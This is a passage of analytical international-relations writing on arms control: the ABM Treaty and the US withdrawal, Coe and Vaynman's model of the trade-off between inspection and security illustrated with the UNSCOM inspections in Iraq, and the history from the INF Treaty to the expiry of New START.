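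Maurer finds that the advocates of advantage lost on the number of sites but won several less conspicuous points. The treaty allowed tests at agreed ranges, even though a complete ban would have been easier to verify. It allowed research on new kinds of defence up to the point of testing. It also let either country withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests", a clause that the Soviet negotiators considered unnecessary. Officials who thought missile defence inherently dangerous could regard the treaty as permanent, while the Pentagon saw it as a way to hold off Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready.

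The freeze on launchers offered a more immediate advantage. The United States had no plans to build more land-based missiles, and its next submarine could not be ready before 1978. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and might have had more than 80 within five years. The briefing notes describe the result as "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own", and they urge readers to compare the agreement with what would happen without one. The notes were prepared to answer critics who thought the Soviets had won, which was a reason to emphasize American gains, but the numbers support their description.

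The White House's own motives are harder to establish. Kissinger wrote in 1969 that an agreement might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best", which combines stability with advantage. Yet in August 1971 he privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the silo sites he was demanding. He wanted to put pressure on the Soviets and to stay consistent with a budget request already before Congress. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative at the talks, argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted an agreement before the 1972 election and that the details did not matter to them. Maurer's case is therefore strong for Laird and Packard but weaker for Nixon and Kissinger, who made the final decisions.

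Two governments can both sign a treaty in the hope of getting ahead if they value different things or expect different futures. The Soviets kept more launchers and the Americans kept their lead in warheads, so each could think it had the better bargain. Suppose each government believes it gains 4 and its rival gains 3, and that k in Grieco's formula is 2. Each then values the treaty at 4 − 2(3 − 4), or 6, which is more than its own gain. Concern about relative gains usually makes agreement harder, but it helps when each side believes it has gained more than the other.

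### Why they signed

Defensive realism explains the central bargain of the ABM Treaty well. Two governments that could not trust each other agreed to leave most of their own territory undefended, because each expected the other to answer a large defence with more missiles. Friendship had little to do with it, since Nixon had announced the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, less than three weeks before the signing. *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons* (1990) goes beyond Waltz and argues that mutual deterrence had by then changed the structure of international politics and made the superpowers its joint custodians. The treaty can be explained without that claim, because two selfish governments could have signed it to avoid an expensive arms race.

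Arguably, neither side gave up much. Congress was reluctant to pay for Safeguard, and in 1970 the Soviets stopped work at Moscow after 64 launchers. The CIA thought they had probably recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm the system. This fits Gray's view that states agree to limit only what they can do without. But the Pentagon was still planning much larger defences, and the Senate might have funded some of them if the Soviets had kept building. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, judges that the treaty prevented a race in missile defences and may have slightly eased the one in offensive missiles. Any easing of the offensive race does seem to have been slight. The agreements left MIRVs alone, which the search for advantage explains better than defensive realism does.

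### More warheads

The Soviets soon fitted their own missiles with MIRVs. Their new land-based missiles were large and increasingly accurate, and the Pentagon came to see them as a threat to Minuteman. MIRVs were dangerous because they gave an advantage to whichever side struck first. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, an attacker can use one missile with ten warheads to destroy five silos and up to five enemy missiles. The American lead had lasted only a few years, which fits Glaser's view that building such missiles was a mistake.

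By 1990 each side had more than 10,000 strategic warheads under the counting rules of a later treaty. The ABM Treaty had therefore not produced the restraint that Kissinger promised Congress, although the totals might have been higher without it. In a statement of 9 May 1972, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), the American delegation warned that the United States could be justified in leaving the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits within five years. No successor agreement was in force after five years, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

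### The American withdrawal

Ronald Reagan's administration reinterpreted the treaty in the 1980s to allow the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme that included weapons in space. The technology was not ready, and the treaty was still in force when Reagan left office. In the 1990s American officials grew more worried about missiles from North Korea and Iraq, which were not parties to the treaty. Bill Clinton's administration tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

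Waltz's theory explains the treaty's end better than Glaser's does. The Soviet Union could have matched a large American defence in 1972, but a much weaker Russia could not in 2001, and the United States left a treaty that no longer suited it, as it had left Bretton Woods. The distribution of power does not explain the timing, because the United States had already been without an equal for ten years. Fear of smaller nuclear states and the arrival of a president who wanted missile defences help explain why it left when it did. Maurer adds that withdrawal completed the original plan for those who had always sought advantage.

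Russia's immediate response was mild. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. In May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to reduce their countries' deployed warheads. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin unveiled several weapons designed to evade missile defences, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and presented them as a reply to the withdrawal.

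Russia did not build up its forces quickly, although a simple version of the offence–defence argument would have predicted that it would. The worked example suggests why. The United States eventually deployed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, officially against North Korea. Even at a generous 80 per cent success rate, they would stop about 35 warheads, and Russia could expect many more than that to survive an attack.

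China had more reason to worry. Around the year 2000, by Waltz's figures, it had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States. If two interceptors were fired at each, fewer than one missile on average would get through, even if the United States had not struck first. China had about 600 warheads by 2024, according to Pentagon estimates, and its officials have long complained about American missile defences. These defences may partly explain why China stopped relying on the small force that Waltz thought sufficient. They are unlikely to be the full explanation, because China's arsenal began its fastest growth nearly twenty years after the treaty ended.

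In 2026 no treaty limits missile defences. Russia still keeps interceptors around Moscow. The United States is developing a much larger system, Golden Dome, which Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. It is meant to protect the whole country from Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones. The plans include interceptors in space, which Article V of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had banned. In May 2025 Russia and China called the project deeply destabilising in a joint statement.

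## Weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Coe and Vaynman think the fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, explains less than it seems to. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output, so rivals could often gain by agreeing on the balance of power that an arms race would produce and skipping the race. Weapons production, unlike a leader's resolve, can be inspected, so a state that means to comply can prove it by letting the other side visit its missile factories. If enough inspection would settle the fear of cheating, we still need to explain why states refuse it.

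Coe and Vaynman's answer is the transparency–security trade-off, the same danger of revealing too much that had made Britain unwilling to show the French its empty military stores. They model the trade-off formally and test the model on Iraq, where twelve years of demands for disarmament ended in an invasion over weapons Iraq no longer had.

### The condition for compliance

The model has two states: A, which monitors, and B, which might arm. In each round, A either offers B a division of what they are disputing or takes some costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to allow inspections, whether to accept the offer and then, secretly, whether to try to arm. If the attempt fails, A may or may not find out. If it succeeds, A always finds out, and B can insist on better terms from then on.

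Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or acts against it. B keeps inspectors out because what they learned would help A in a war, not to hide its weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that A already knows B is arming in this situation. A state with no weapons programme could also keep inspectors out to avoid helping an enemy in a war.

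Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A gives it better terms than it would otherwise get. A withdraws those terms if it catches B cheating. B will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight B gives the next round relative to the present one | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one round | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that fails | to be found |
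| k | What an attempt costs B (unrelated to the k in Grieco's formula) | 0.1 |
| S | What A and B together gain from the deal, compared with what they would have if it broke down | 3 |
| W | Value to B of being newly armed | W − V = 10 |
| V | Value to B of its position after A catches and punishes it | |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of arming successfully times the gain from doing so, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward that B expects to lose by cheating. The reward can be at most S, because A would be better off without the deal if it had to concede more. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then knows about it, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The sum of those two probabilities is in the square brackets.

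With the invented numbers, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.85. The expected loss is 2.85 × (0.1 + 0.9τ). The loss at least equals the temptation when τ is about 0.22 or more, so A needs at least about a 22 per cent chance of noticing each failed attempt.

This may not reassure A much, because if B kept trying despite the odds, then about one time in three it would succeed before A caught it. The deal holds because B can see that cheating is not worth the risk.

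The required τ depends heavily on how good B is at making weapons and how much cheating is worth to it. If B were better at making weapons, so that λ were 0.2, τ would have to be about 0.54. If cheating were worth half as much to B, so that W − V were 5, a τ of about 0.04 would be enough. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less when both sides already have many. Fearon's model also counts against complete disarmament, but for a different reason.

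### When inspection is too dangerous

Suppose now that any inspection that raises τ above 0.15 would reveal so much about B's defences that A would rather attack than keep the deal. A needs a τ of at least 0.22 to be sure that B is complying, but B cannot safely allow more than 0.15, so no deal is possible. A could promise not to use what its inspectors learned, but under anarchy nobody could enforce the promise.

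The ceiling of 0.15 represents a second condition in the model. Roughly, each side must get at least as much from a settlement as it could get without one, A by attacking B after B has opened itself to inspection, and B by expelling the inspectors and arming. Everything in dispute is worth 1 per round, or 20 over time with δ at 0.95. If A could expect 10 from an attack and B could expect 9 from expelling the inspectors, some division of the 20 satisfies both. If the inspectors' discoveries raise A's figure to 12, the two claims total 21 and no division can satisfy both.

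Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible without the trade-off, that is, if inspection gives A no military advantage. B could then open itself to inspection as far as A wished, and both would save the cost of arming or fighting. This would hold whatever B's ambitions were, and even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. A would see the cheating at once and respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing.

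Two assumptions explain why that seems to contradict the earlier point that detection is of little use to a state that cannot respond in time. The proof treats each round as short, so B cannot get far before A can react. In the invented example, if B's chance of success in a single round were above about 0.31 and nothing else changed, even certain detection would not deter B. The model also assumes that failed attempts do not make later ones more likely to succeed. The appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, but there too a state that has held back for ten years is no slower to arm than one that has been trying all along. Real weapons industries lose skilled workers and close factories, so a state may well respond more slowly after years of keeping a treaty.

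The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, so inspectors can check a ban on making nuclear explosive material without searching the whole country. A ban on turning that material into bombs is harder to check, because the work is quick, needs little space and can pass for ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors might have to visit many military bases. The trade-off also depends on what else they would find there. In an open society, a free press has already published much of what they would learn, and civilian firms may own the relevant sites. In a dictatorship, the buildings that hold weapons documents may also hold secrets the ruler needs to keep to stay alive.

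### Palaces and hidden antennas

Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. In April 1991 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missiles that could fly further than 150 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq had to declare its programmes and bore the burden of proof. Compliance would lead to a decision on lifting sanctions, and the Council could use force if Iraq refused. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) shared the inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which dealt with nuclear sites.

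Other governments had little reason to trust what Iraq said about its weapons. Before the 1991 war, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had missed a nuclear weapons programme that cost billions of dollars, according to the Washington Institute. Kenneth Pollack, a CIA military analyst at the time, recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* (2004) that the CIA's technical experts thought Iraq was much further from a bomb than inspectors later found.

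Iraq continued to hide weapons activities after 1991. A 2006 CIA review, which Time quotes, concludes that Iraqi leaders panicked when inspections were more intrusive than they had expected. They secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, then got rid of the evidence. This left Iraq with fewer weapons but no good way to prove it. Inspectors learned the extent of the biological programme only after a family quarrel led Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, to defect in 1995. In the model's terms, Iraq had kept its scientists and could rearm quickly, and American intelligence could not reliably detect rearmament without inspectors on the ground.

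The worst disputes over access concerned Saddam's palaces and his Special Security Office. The palaces were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. An inspector who questioned its officers about missing documents might find out how he protected himself. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research in captured Iraqi records, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. In recordings of their meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

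Saddam had grounds for this fear. The United States was running a covert campaign to help Iraqis overthrow him, and he had already survived uprisings and coup plots. Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had also used UNSCOM's camera system, which monitored more than 300 sites. Inspectors at first collected the tapes in person, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept the Iraqi army's communications. The United States did not tell UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, or his successor, Richard Butler. UNSCOM's leaders did know about a second operation, which intercepted the radio messages Iraqis used to direct their concealment.

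Ekeus doubted the story about the antennas because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and should have found them. Gellman's sources were anonymous, but the American government did little to refute their claims. It had confirmed the second operation and would not comment directly on the first, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

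It is less clear whether the United States used the inspections to try to topple Saddam. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* relays press reports from January 1999 that the United States had eavesdropped on the units responsible for his security. Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned from UNSCOM in 1998, wrote that nine CIA officers were in Iraq with an inspection team during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised the attempt. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* mentions that Ritter did not prove all his claims, and quotes the White House denying that any intelligence collected for UNSCOM was used for regime change.

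The inspections could endanger Saddam even if they were not aimed at him. A senior American official told reporters that unrelated intelligence had been "a kind of windfall", because the Iraqis who obstructed UNSCOM also belonged to Saddam's inner circle. This is almost exactly the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Gellman reports that American officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms control inspections but thought discovery unlikely. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN headquarters. Britain intercepted the agent's message to Tehran and asked the Americans for an explanation in May 1997.

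UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of bombing (Frontline, *Spying on Saddam*, 1999), and Iraq did not let it return. In March 1999 a UN panel concluded that most of the banned programmes were gone, but that inspectors still had critical gaps in their knowledge, especially about biological weapons. The Security Council created a successor to UNSCOM a year after the bombing (Ritter, *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, 2000), but Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until November 2002.

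The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. Their search team, the Iraq Survey Group, could go anywhere. It found laboratories with equipment suitable for weapons research but no weapons or active programmes, according to the Acronym Institute. American troops later found chemical shells from the 1980s. In its final report, part of which appears in the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the Group judged that Iraq's weapons capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991".

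### How each side misread the other

Senior American officials took Saddam's obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts suggested that he might also be protecting himself. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme and could build a bomb by the end of the decade, according to *Case Study* (2005), by the commission that investigated the intelligence failure. The agencies had little direct evidence, but they did not expect to find much because Iraq had hidden its programmes well in the past.

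Failing to find weapons programmes in Iraq was only weak evidence that none existed. If analysts thought it 80 per cent likely that Iraq had active programmes, and believed that it could hide them nine times out of ten, finding nothing should have lowered their estimate only to about 78 per cent. This reasoning was sound if Iraq really was that good at hiding things, but it left Iraq with almost no way to persuade analysts that it had no programmes.

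According to the CIA review, Iraq made "clumsy but genuine" moves towards openness, which analysts took as further signs of concealment. The National Security Archive (2012), which obtained the review, reports that it blamed analysts for failing to see events as a paranoid dictatorship would. Others in Washington concluded that UNSCOM had not been intrusive enough. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* called for inspectors to have access at any time and in any place, the kind of inspection Saddam had most reason to fear.

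Saddam greatly overestimated the CIA's spying ability and was convinced that it knew he had no banned weapons, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* (2004). If so, he could easily have taken the demands for inspection as a pretext. A former CIA officer whom a senior Iraqi official contacted shortly before the invasion said the Iraqis really thought they could make a deal. Pincus (2012) adds that Saddam misjudged what the inspectors could find and how the United States and its allies would respond.

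These mistakes fit the model poorly, because it assumes that both states know everything except whether B has just tried to arm. A therefore knows exactly what B has to fear from inspectors. The Americans mostly did not know what Saddam Hussein had to fear, so a refusal made them more certain of his guilt when it should have changed their view little. The model also leaves out false alarms, such as the estimate of October 2002, in which A thinks it has caught B arming when B has done nothing. Coe and Vaynman say that occasional false alarms would not change their results much, but that frequent ones make a deal harder to sustain, because A may punish an honest state.

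### Would better inspections have prevented the war?

Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered his regime, Saddam could have accepted as many as Washington wanted, and there would have been no war. This assumes that the United States mainly wanted Iraq to disarm. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), published two months before the invasion, argued that Bush and Congress wanted regime change, which no other Security Council member had as its official policy. If Washington was determined to remove Saddam, proof of disarmament would not have satisfied it, and he could expect little reward for providing any.

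*Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) describes the continuing dispute over how much the White House shaped the intelligence. Pollack thinks the agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes and the administration then exaggerated their estimates to argue for immediate war.

The last months before the invasion are also awkward for the theory. The Security Council demanded immediate access to every site, including the palaces, and Iraq largely complied, but the United States invaded less than four months after inspections resumed. Coe and Vaynman could reply that a deal needed permanent inspections, and that Iraq had opened up only with an invasion force gathering nearby. That reply is reasonable, but B still accepted dangerous inspections, and A attacked without finding the weapons it was looking for.

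Saddam may have had other reasons for keeping inspectors at a distance. The CIA's report concludes that he wanted to end sanctions while keeping the scientific knowledge to rebuild his weapons afterwards, with as little foreign intrusion and loss of face as possible. Much of the evidence comes from prisoners who feared prosecution, and the regime seems to have burned its policy files on security, but the conclusion fits his earlier behaviour. Many writers have also thought that he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, but Coe and Vaynman reject this because the captured records do not support it. The CIA's report names Iran as his main reason for wanting such weapons in the future, but that is not evidence that he was bluffing about having them.

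Structural realism also has trouble explaining Saddam's behavior because it treats a state as a single actor that wants to survive, while he feared the inspectors mainly as a threat to himself. The CIA found that he did not distinguish his own security from Iraq's. Another Iraqi government could have worried just as much about Iran or the United States and still have let inspectors into the palaces.

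### How common is the problem?

Besides Iraq, Coe and Vaynman study the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, and infer that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial part of all failures to control arms. The figure shows that these rivalries were important, but it includes all the money spent in them, whatever kept the rivals from agreeing. It therefore does not show how much money safer inspections would have saved.

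They chose the cases for variety in period, weapons and type of state. This is a sensible way to see how widely a theory might apply, but it cannot show how often the trade-off is decisive. They also rely heavily on what officials said about inspection, which can mislead. Their appendix notes that the United States sometimes proposed inspections in the Cold War that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and look bad. The theory also predicts that rivals will limit any weapon they can check well enough without inspectors. In 1922, navies could easily count cruisers but did not agree to limit their number, which is evidence against this prediction.

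An outside monitor could ease the trade-off by going wherever it needed to and telling the other government only whether the inspected state was complying. The other government would have to trust the monitor to report violations, and the inspected state would have to trust that no spies had joined it. UNSCOM was supposed to be roughly this kind of monitor, but it borrowed experts and equipment from governments, including the United States, which was trying to overthrow Saddam. The 1999 UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible. This would have reduced divided loyalties, though the inspectors might still have needed American equipment.

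Butler, who had spent most of his career in arms control, told an associate that if the reports of spying were true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, said that nobody should treat Iraq as a precedent, because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. But governments that are free to refuse inspectors have even more reason to consider what happened to Iraq before admitting them.

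Negotiators can also keep inspectors away from the most sensitive places. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman defend it, arguing that access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets for an attack, so Iran might have refused any deal that included them.

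## From the INF Treaty to the end of New START

In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each country inspect the other's missile bases. By the 1991 deadline, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The treaty ended in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026.

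### How the inspectors got in

The dispute began with the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel them if the Soviets scrapped all their missiles of this kind. In *No Losers*, George Perkovich traces this "zero" proposal partly to domestic politics. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded Reagan to make it when the administration needed to look interested in arms control so that Congress would pay for new weapons. The Soviets refused. They would have had to give up missiles they had already deployed, while the United States would have given up missiles that were not yet in place.

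In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the mountains near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. The Soviet delegation left the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived.

Verification would have been a serious obstacle even if the two governments had agreed on numbers. Satellites could count the fixed silos that SALT had limited, but these missiles were smaller, and their launchers could move at night. The Americans therefore asked for "anytime anywhere" inspections of almost any site connected with missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviets thought the inspectors would learn about weapons that the treaty did not cover. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories and might learn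 about stealth technology and radar. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections.

After talks resumed in 1985, the Americans narrowed their demand to permanent access to one missile factory, at Votkinsk. It had made the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside. American inspectors lived nearby and checked what came out of the gates. They used a sensor to determine whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning how the permitted one worked. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah, and each country also inspected the other's bases and watched it destroy its missiles.

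The Americans knew that the Soviets could still hide some missiles. They could accept this because each country had more than 10,000 long-range warheads, so a few hidden SS-20s would hardly have changed the balance. The complete ban also made violations easier to prove, because a single missile, test flight or training exercise was enough. Under a limit of 100 missiles, an inspector who found one would have had to work out whether the total exceeded 100. Coe and Vaynman's general point that a limit of zero needs more inspection applies better to nuclear warheads, which are easy to hide and need no test flights.

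Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty became possible when both governments decided that inspection would do little harm to their security. The sensor and the narrower access explain the American change well. The Soviet change owed more to politics. The factories had changed little since 1983, but Gorbachev and his colleagues came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore cannot explain the timing without an account of why new leaders judged it differently.

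### Concessions, upheaval or decline

Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist who studies trust between states, judges Gorbachev's concessions much as Glaser does, by asking whether a greedy state would have been reluctant to make them. Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than two missiles for every American one and dropped the Soviet demand to count British and French weapons. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks. The next year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep the tanks and the territory from which they would advance.

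By Kydd's standard, the INF Treaty was only a moderately informative signal, because a greedy Soviet leader might also have accepted it. The Soviet Union could still hit the same cities with other missiles, and the treaty eliminated the Pershing II, an American missile that could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. The later Soviet troop cuts and retreat from Eastern Europe were much harder to explain as a trick.

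Vaynman (2026) argues that political upheaval can make arms control possible before either side trusts the other. A new leader, a change of ministers or widespread protest makes foreign governments less sure of their beliefs about a rival. If they had expected it to cheat, they now see some chance that it would comply, which may be enough to justify a deal with strict inspection. If they had expected it to comply, they may want a written agreement where an informal understanding used to be enough.

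Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose a government gains 4 from an informal understanding if its rival complies and loses 10 if the rival cheats. Regular reports reduce the gain slightly, to 3.8, but give some warning of cheating, which limits the loss to 5. Close inspection reduces the gain to 3, partly because it exposes secrets, but it catches cheating early and limits the loss to 2. Having no arrangement is worth 0. The table gives the expected value of each arrangement.

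| Chance that the rival complies | Informal understanding | Agreement with reports | Agreement with close inspection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.6 | −4.1 | −1.5 | No arrangement |
| 50% | −3.0 | −0.6 | 0.5 | Close inspection |
| 85% | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 | Reports |
| 98% | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 | Informal understanding |

A government that raises its estimate of the chance that its rival will comply from 10 to 50 per cent should sign the inspected agreement, even though it still thinks the rival is as likely to cheat as not. Vaynman calls this path "risking". If the estimate instead falls from 98 to 85 per cent, the government should ask for a treaty with reports, which she calls "hedging".

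In the "risking" case, however, the government has become both more hopeful and less certain. A convincing concession that raised its estimate to 50 per cent would have the same effect. Kydd and Vaynman therefore disagree mainly about what changes a government's mind and how much trust it needs before it signs.

The timing of the treaty favours Vaynman's account. Reagan's advisers still disagreed about Soviet intentions three months before the signing, and both governments wanted close inspection because they remained suspicious. The Soviets also had doubts about Reagan. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying the Republicans' losses in that year's elections and the Iran–Contra scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran. Kydd's account better fits the next two years, when Soviet concessions convinced many Western leaders that the Cold War was ending.

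Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982 and his two successors died in 1984 and 1985, but the first two changes of leader produced no INF agreement. Vaynman treats Gorbachev's rise as different. Gorbachev replaced many senior officials, including Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister since 1957. These changes gave the Americans better reason to doubt their old assumptions, but they also make it harder to separate the effect of uncertainty about Gorbachev from the effect of what he wanted.

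Many realists give a simpler explanation. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union retreated because it could no longer afford to compete. Its economy had slowed, its technology was falling behind, and it spent a much larger share of its output on defence than the United States did. This explanation also challenges Kydd, because a greedy state that was running out of money might make the same concessions as a peaceful one. Japan's acceptance of 60 per cent in 1922 raised the same problem.

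Soviet decline is a better explanation for Moscow's desire to spend less than for the INF Treaty. The economy was already struggling in 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks. To save money, Moscow could have stopped building missiles without a treaty or inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant, and it could have kept the SS-20s it had already paid for. Brooks and Wohlforth can reasonably answer that governments take time to admit decline. Decline probably made a Soviet leader like Gorbachev more likely, and it certainly narrowed his choices, but the treaty's terms depended on what each government believed about the other.

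### What Vaynman's data show

Vaynman's dataset of about 225 agreements is the broadest evidence for her theory. For each, she records whether the parties only promised to comply, exchanged reports, or accepted closer monitoring such as inspections. In the 2014 dissertation that the book grew from, she tested the argument on agreements from 1816 to 2007, comparing pairs of states that reached agreements with pairs that did not and allowing for other influences on arms control.

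She found that leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. As the theory predicts, such upheaval favoured agreements with light monitoring between states that had been fairly cooperative, and agreements with intrusive monitoring between strong competitors.

Upheaval and arms control could be associated for other reasons. New leaders may want different policies, in which case their aims matter more than the uncertainty they create. Defeat in war can also bring down a government and allow the victors to impose disarmament, as happened to Germany after the First World War. Upheaval and arms control would then occur together even if neither government had become less certain about the other.

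Vaynman's case studies help show whether uncertainty influenced negotiators. One covers the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which followed food riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel. Another covers the 1999 Lahore Declaration, a lightly monitored agreement between India and Pakistan that she uses to illustrate hedging. Iran is a less clear example, because its 2015 nuclear deal followed the election of a new president, but a proposal to exchange nuclear fuel had failed in 2009, during large protests over a disputed election. Unrest may make foreign governments more willing to risk an agreement but leave the government at home too weak to make one.

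### The INF Treaty breaks down

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and by 2017 Russia had begun deploying it. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian experts, judges that the body the treaty set up to settle such disputes was ineffective. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

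American intelligence found Russia's violation of the INF Treaty without inspectors, but the United States could not persuade Russia to reverse it. In the formula for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a cheater loses something once its rival responds. Russia probably expected to lose little, because the United States had no similar missile ready and NATO governments were not eager to host one.

Perkovich suggests that Russia may have thought the INF Treaty had become unfair as the balance of forces changed. China and several other countries near Russia had missiles that the treaty barred Russia and the United States from building. The American commander in the Pacific told Congress in 2017 that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. This fits Waltz's claim that treaties must stay close to the distribution of power, since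 the treaty limited two countries while others went on building missiles.

Within three weeks of leaving the INF Treaty, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. It sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in 2024. Later that year, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The treaty's end cannot explain all of this competition, because Russia had started violating the treaty long before then, but it did free the United States to test and deploy such missiles too.

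### New START runs out

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, plus another 100 non-deployed launchers and bombers. The treaty provided for data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year. Earlier treaties and unilateral decisions had already greatly reduced the arsenals. Perkovich puts peak stockpiles at about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads, and the current figure at roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each.

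Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that the United States wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while the West was helping Ukraine to attack them. American officials rejected this account, and he may have wanted to pressure Ukraine's supporters. But Russia had reason to worry about inspections, because Ukrainian drones had struck one of its bomber bases two months earlier and a visitor to such a base could learn things that would help an attacker.

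Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits anyway. In the last full exchange of data, in September 2022, Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420. Both countries then showed restraint for three years without inspections, although the State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024. This is some evidence for Schelling and Halperin's view that tacit understandings can limit arms. It is also consistent with Waltz's argument, since neither country had much to gain from loading a few hundred more warheads.

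In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. He also wanted Washington not to upset the balance in other ways, particularly by expanding its missile defences. Donald Trump called the idea good, but the Quincy Institute quotes him as saying of the treaty in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires". He wanted a better agreement that included other countries.

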